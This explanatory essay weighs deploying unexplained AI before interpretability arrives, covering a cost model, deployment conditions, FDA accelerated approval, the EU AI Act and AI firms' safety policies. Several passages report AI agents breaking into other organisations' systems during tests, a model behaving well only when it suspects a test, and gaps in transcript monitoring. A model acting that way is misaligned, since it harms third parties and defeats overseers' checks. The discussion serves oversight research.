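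If a product sells without an explanation, its maker has less reason to pay for one. Some doctors seem content to use unexplained products. *Building a house without foundations*, an interview study covering 24 countries, quotes an intensive-care physician who expected everybody to be happy as long as the black box worked, and unhappy once it stopped working or people used it for something unintended. Another said that anaesthetists already use monitors with patented algorithms and "just get a number". A third, however, thought most users would want more explanation. The interviews show that some doctors accept unexplained products, but not how common that attitude is.

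There is some evidence from behaviour too. Many health care organisations kept using Epic's original sepsis model for years after the Michigan study. Goodfire estimated that interpretability was still a tiny field in 2025, despite ChatGPT's success. Companies can also benefit as much from claiming to explain their systems as from explaining them. Information Age's *Explainable AI* criticised "bullish claims" from organisations following the trend, and doubted that anyone could have pioneered explainable AI for 25 years.

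The argument for deploying first is that use supplies both the data and the motive for research, as LeCun said of theorists. This happened with aspirin, whose eventual explanation gave chemists leads for better painkillers, and to some extent it has happened with AI. Falcon's makers added reasons to fraud alerts because investigators needed them, and attacks by AI agents gave Anthropic's researchers urgent questions to answer. But that urgency also drew the team away from its long-term work towards full understanding.

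Explanations seem to have kept their commercial value where customers could not use a product without them, as with credit refusals and fraud alerts. Elsewhere, the work depended more on researchers' own interest and on fear of accidents. This pattern comes from a few cases and could have other causes, since no one can observe how quickly research would have gone if companies had waited.

### What a promise of explanation is worth

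A simple model, with invented numbers, shows when such a promise should change a decision to deploy. A system brings a benefit b each year for N years. With probability p it has a hidden flaw that costs h a year. With probability q an explanation arrives at year T, reveals the flaw and lets people fix it. The flaw then costs h for only T years instead of N, so the average cost is

ph[(1 − q)N + qT] = ph[N − q(N − T)]

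Deployment pays if

bN > ph[N − q(N − T)]

and the promise is therefore worth phq(N − T).

Suppose a system provides a benefit of b = 10 a year for N = 10 years, and has a probability p = 0.2 of containing a flaw that does h = 60 of harm a year. The total benefit is 100 and the average harm is 0.2 × 60 × 10 = 120, so deployment without an explanation loses 20 on average. To break even, the promise of a later explanation must be worth 20.

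| Explanation arrives after | Chance it must have for deployment to pay |
|---|---|
| 4 years | More than 28% |
| 6 years | More than 42% |
| 8 years | More than 83% |
| 9 years | Even certainty is not enough |

The promise affects the decision only if the risk, p, is between about 17% and 42%. Below that range, deployment is a good bet even without an explanation, but above it, deployment is a bad bet even if an explanation is certain to come after four years.

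The calculation assumes that the benefit and the harm are steady, that a year's benefit counts the same whenever it comes, that the fix is free and complete, and that nobody finds the flaw without an explanation. Here q is the chance of an explanation good enough to expose the flaw, which is lower than the chance of some explanation.

So far the alternative to deploying at once has been never deploying, but people could also wait for the explanation before deploying. With T = 4, waiting yields the benefit for the last six years if the explanation comes, which is worth 60q on average. Deploying at once is worth 72q − 20, which is less for every q, because each unexplained year brings a benefit of 10 and an average harm of 12, for an average loss of 2.

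Deploying first can be the better bet only if using a system makes an explanation more likely or brings it sooner. If waiting gives a 30% chance of an explanation at year 4, deployment has to raise that chance above 53%. The case for deploying first therefore depends mostly on the claim that use drives research, and there is little evidence for that claim.

In this example, monitoring gives a better result than a promised explanation. Suppose nobody ever explains the system, but its operator notices the harm after one year and switches it off. The average result is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (10 − 60) = 70, compared with 52 for an explanation that is certain to arrive at year 4. But the operator has to look for harm, and may not want to. A company that bears only half of the harm would expect a benefit of 100 and a harm to itself of 60, so it would deploy even though the total expected harm exceeds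 the benefit.

Irreversible harm changes the result most. If half of the yearly harm continued after the fix, an explanation at year 4 would need to be 56% likely instead of 28%. If all of it continued, the promise would be worth nothing. If the flaw did all 600 of its harm in the first year, the average harm would be 120 however good the later explanation or monitoring was, and only what people had learned before deployment could reduce it.

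## What deployment could be made to depend on

A regulator, hospital or company that does not want to rely on a promised explanation can attach conditions to deployment. The table lists six conditions alongside failures and disputed systems from lending, courts, medicine and AI research.

| Condition | What it could have caught or limited | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Performance good enough without any explanation | Epic's sepsis model | The asthma rule, except in a trial of real admissions |
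| Proof that no interpretable model does as well | COMPAS | Epic's sepsis model, which was already a simple model |
| Explanations that pass a faithfulness test | Saliency maps that ignored the network's weights | The billing codes behind Epic's definition of sepsis |
| Monitoring and incident reporting | Break-ins by AI agents | Harm that nobody recognises as harm |
| Limits on scale and a way to withdraw | The spread of Epic's model to hundreds of hospitals | Flaws too rare to appear in a small rollout |
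| A dated research commitment with a penalty | Research programmes that companies abandoned | Harm done before the date |

### Evidence that would be enough without an explanation

Under this condition, a developer must show that a system works well enough to justify its use even if nobody ever explains it. In the worked model of a hidden flaw, that means setting the chance of an explanation to zero. Alex John London proposed a version of this condition for medicine, and so did Marzyeh Ghassemi's team. The FDA also asks for evidence of safety and effectiveness, although most AI devices qualify by resembling one already on sale.

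The evidence has to match the decision that the system will influence. A hospital that had scored Epic's model only on predictions made before treatment could have rejected it. To catch the asthma rule, it would have needed a trial in which doctors acted on the model's advice, and such trials have to be large. Suppose 10% of patients die under standard care and a new system might cut that to 9%. The usual formula for the number of patients in each half of the trial is

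n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates, and 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 0.10 and 0.09, n is about 13,500, so the trial needs about 27,000 patients. The developer may well have replaced the model before it ends. No single trial could cover all the uses of a language model, either.

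### Rudin's rule

In her 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well. She also proposed a milder rule requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

A developer can show that people looked for a good interpretable model and failed to find one, but can't prove that none exists. A workable rule would have to specify who looks, for how long, and how close in performance two models must be to count as equal. For example, an independent team could have three months to build an interpretable model from the training data, and the developer could deploy the opaque model only if it beat the team's best model by an agreed margin on new cases.

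The answer would also change over time. The pneumonia project's neural network might have passed in the mid-1990s, before Caruana and colleagues built more accurate readable models. Permission under such a rule should expire, so that someone has to repeat the search.

The main cost is skilled analysts' time. Companies would also lose income, because it is hard to charge much for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. The rule would probably change little for X-rays or chatbots, where nobody has a fully readable model that performs nearly as well as an opaque one. The milder version is cheaper, but a developer who wants to keep an opaque model has little reason to work hard on the readable one.

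### Explanations that pass a test

American lending law and the EU's Court of Justice both require accurate explanations, but neither sets a test for accuracy. Regulators could adopt FinRegLab's method, which changes the factors named in an explanation and reruns the model. They might require, for instance, that in 95% of sampled refusals, changing the named factors moves the score more than changing randomly chosen ones does.

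Such a test is fairly easy to run on a credit model, which can rescore an application almost instantly. It is harder with images, because blanking out part of an X-ray creates a picture unlike any the network was trained on, and the network's output may change for that reason alone. Companies would also learn to pass whichever test the regulator chose, so the regulator would need to vary it.

A faithful explanation can still describe a bad model, so someone would also have to judge whether the reasons made sense.

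### Monitoring and incident reports

This condition requires the operator to keep records, search them for harm and report what it finds to someone outside the company. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state defines these incidents narrowly, so a break-in that injures nobody may not count.

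Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company overlooked an incident in its own records. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems during security tests. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI models. In them, staff found a fourth case, from January.

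Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four cases and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but one incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and staff found it because they were preparing to show their records to outsiders. The final check also relied on Claude to judge Claude models, which could share its blind spots.

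### Limits on scale, and a way back

A developer can start with a few hospitals or a small share of users and expand only if nothing goes wrong. How much this reveals depends on how rare the flaw is. If a flaw causes harm in a fraction r of uses, the chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A limited rollout can reveal common flaws but can easily miss rare ones. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 uses, there is only a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 uses, compared with a 95% chance in 30,000. Limiting the rollout also caps the harm from both kinds of flaw, but it makes most people wait longer for the benefits.

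To withdraw a system, an operator needs an older version or staff who can still do the work without it, and someone with the authority to switch it off. Evidence of a problem may not be enough, as the continued use of Epic's original sepsis model suggests. The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, included a partial procedure for withdrawal. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable of dangerous tasks than it had appeared in tests, the company would stop supplying it to new customers and review existing uses. Companies that publish a model's weights cannot do even this, because other people keep their copies.

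### Drugs sold before the proof

None of the dated promises about explaining AI, from DARPA's to Amodei's, came with a stated penalty for missing the date. American drug regulation has a close precedent for such a penalty. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious illnesses based on evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails, or the company never completes it, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

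Many of these trials have been late. In September 2022 the US health department's inspector general reported that the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had unfinished trials, including 35 with at least one trial past its original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs whose trials were overdue.

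In a 2024 study in JAMA, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed up 46 cancer drug uses for which the FDA had granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Every trial had therefore had more than five years.

| Outcome | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided | 7 | 15% |

Trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 uses. At least nine uses therefore won regular approval without such proof, often because the FDA accepted another indirect measure, such as the time before a tumour grew. Under the categories used here for AI promises, these cases count as promises kept in a narrower form.

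A drug could stay on sale for years even after clearly failing the trial meant to confirm its benefit. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, and the FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in 2020, but the maker contested the proposal and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

A company can profit by delaying a trial that might end a drug's sales. If the drug earns r a year and the trial has a probability f of ending its sales, each year of delay is worth about f × r to the company. For a drug that earns $200 million a year and has a 40% chance of failure, that is $80 million. This estimate leaves out the extra sales that a successful trial might bring, but a fine of a few million dollars would clearly be too small to change the company's decision.

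Congress tightened the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirming trial under way before approval, and companies must report progress every six months. The FDA can also now penalise companies that fail to pursue the trial diligently, and Congress shortened the procedure for withdrawing approval. The FDA first used that procedure in February 2024, against the cancer drug Pepaxto, three years after approving it. Pepaxto's maker had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021, so the case shows little about how quickly the FDA could remove a profitable drug. Most trials that began under the new rules have not had time to be seriously late.

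The lesson of the reform for AI is that the research needed to explain a system should start before deployment, while the developer still wants permission. Someone other than the developer should decide whether the result is good enough. Permission that expires on a fixed date would give the developer a stronger incentive to finish than permission a regulator must fight to revoke, because the developer would lose sales by delaying.

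Buyers can also apply pressure. When the FDA gave accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021, it allowed about nine years for a trial to confirm the drug's benefit. In 2022, Medicare limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and in 2024 the drug's maker, Biogen, announced that it would stop selling it. A public hospital system could similarly restrict an unexplained AI diagnostic tool to research until its developer delivered the promised evidence.

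The precedent is limited because drug companies know how to run a trial, but nobody yet knows how to explain a large network fully. Researchers could do everything possible and still miss the deadline, and withdrawing the system might then hurt its users more than keeping it. In such cases, barring new customers or riskier uses might be a better penalty. The deadline should also be for something testable, such as finding a stated share of deliberately hidden faults, since "understanding the model" could mean almost anything.

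### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, grade exams or assess creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. Three of the Act's articles deal with explanation.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy and known risks, but they have to describe features that help explain its output only "where applicable", so an opaque model can comply if its instructions are good.

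Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, guard against trusting it too readily, overrule it and stop it. Such oversight could support the kind of withdrawal that was missing when hospitals used Epic's model, provided the overseers have the time and authority to act.

Under Article 86, a person seriously harmed by a decision has the right to ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A bank could perhaps satisfy this by saying that a credit score weighed heavily and that the applicant's debts were high relative to income. The article covers only a list of uses that includes credit scoring but not ordinary medical devices, so a patient could not use it to ask how a network had analysed an X-ray.

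None of the three sets a test of faithfulness or makes a sale depend on understanding the model's computations. For most of the listed uses, developers also assess their own compliance. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) warned that without scientific thresholds such rules could become a "box-ticking" exercise. They quoted the 2021 draft of Article 13. The final Act is more specific about instructions, but their objection still holds. They also expected a proposed EU liability law to push companies towards explanation, because it would have made courts more willing to presume that an opaque system had caused a claimant's loss. The European Commission abandoned that proposal in 2025.

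The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards for companies to follow were not ready. Under the changes agreed in 2026, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Articles 13 and 14 therefore do not yet bind anyone, and Article 86 depends on the same definition of high risk. The EU let companies keep selling the systems during the delay, much as American patients kept receiving drugs whose trials were overdue.

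### Whether AI companies wait for interpretability

The companies that build the most capable models have written their own safety frameworks, and none of the three main frameworks makes release depend on interpretability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 tie safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone understands how it works. Google DeepMind planned to watch for deception by monitoring models' written reasoning, and to research alternatives in case that stopped working.

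The closest any developer came to making deployment depend on explaining its models was Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. The policy also sketched what much more capable models would need, including enough progress in interpretability, alignment training and testing to make an "affirmative case" that the models would not undermine Anthropic's safety measures or cause a catastrophe. Anthropic called this sketch an early guess, so it does not count as a promise.

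The firm part of the policy lasted more than two years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. By then, once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, the company required an affirmative case that identified the main risks from misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them. The case did not have to rely on interpretability. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than the company would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

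Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its plans for models that can automate AI research include alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability". Its published safety goals are "not hard commitments", though it will grade its own progress towards them. The chief executive and one other officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If their case relies heavily on the argument that competitors create similar risks anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve it.

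Anthropic says it made the change because a company that pauses alone may let the least careful developers set the pace. It kept one firm commitment, which is to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then need a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but the argument would not have to be based on interpretability.

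GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, judged in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow. It also feared that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute in which Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The drug precedent supports part of each view. A promise to stop is worth little if the company would not carry it out, which is why Congress gave the power to withdraw drugs to the FDA rather than to drug makers.

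### How the August 2026 risk report uses such evidence

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". The report bases this on experience with earlier models, exercises in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, Anthropic's review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Interpretability can contribute to the assessment, and the February report included a heading for "exploratory interpretability investigations". But the main claims in the August argument do not include the claim that anyone can read a model's goals from its weights.

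Several imperfect checks can together provide strong evidence if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four checks would miss 30% of badly misaligned models. About 0.8% of those models (0.3⁴) would pass all four if the checks fail independently, but 30% would pass if every check misses the same models. A model that recognises tests could wrongly pass several checks, and Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument. Interpretability is valuable here because it might catch a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

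Anthropic has already changed its risk ratings once. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic concluded in April that its model Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. In August, after the break-ins, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty. The August report also covered a model that was not yet public but that staff were already using heavily to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A condition that applies only at public release would come too late to prevent harm done inside the company.

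METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess its reasoning but not repeat its experiments or examine the model's internals. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

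METR had much better access when it reviewed the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was more critical of the previous edition, from February. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it did not think the company had adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. Neither disagreement obliged Anthropic to withdraw or delay anything, because its policy leaves the final decision to its own executives.

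### Who pays for the conditions

Conditions on deployment can protect large companies from smaller competitors. A trial of 27,000 patients at $500 each would cost $13.5 million, which is $27,000 per customer for a company with 500 hospital customers and $1.35 million per customer for a start-up with ten. Public test data and requirements that grow with the number of users would reduce this advantage, and Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Large companies may also shape the rules. Among other things, Calvin criticized a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have replaced significant parts of state law. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better.

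Delay also harms people. The FDA created accelerated approval during the AIDS epidemic, when patients were dying while they waited for trials to finish. If it had insisted on proof first, some patients would have waited years longer for the 20 cancer treatments that did prove their benefit. This is a strong argument against imposing the same conditions on every AI system. Fraud alerts can reasonably be deployed with monitoring alone, but a system that decides who gets intensive care needs evidence before it is deployed.

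Chung and colleagues' objection is harder to answer with exemptions. If the law requires an explanation and nobody checks it, the cheapest way to comply is to produce one that looks good, and companies may spend money on that instead of on safety. Requiring more explanations would make this worse. Regulators could instead rerun a sample of refused loan applications themselves, or choose and pay the people who count a hospital's missed cases, so that a persuasive heat map or list of reasons would not be enough to pass.
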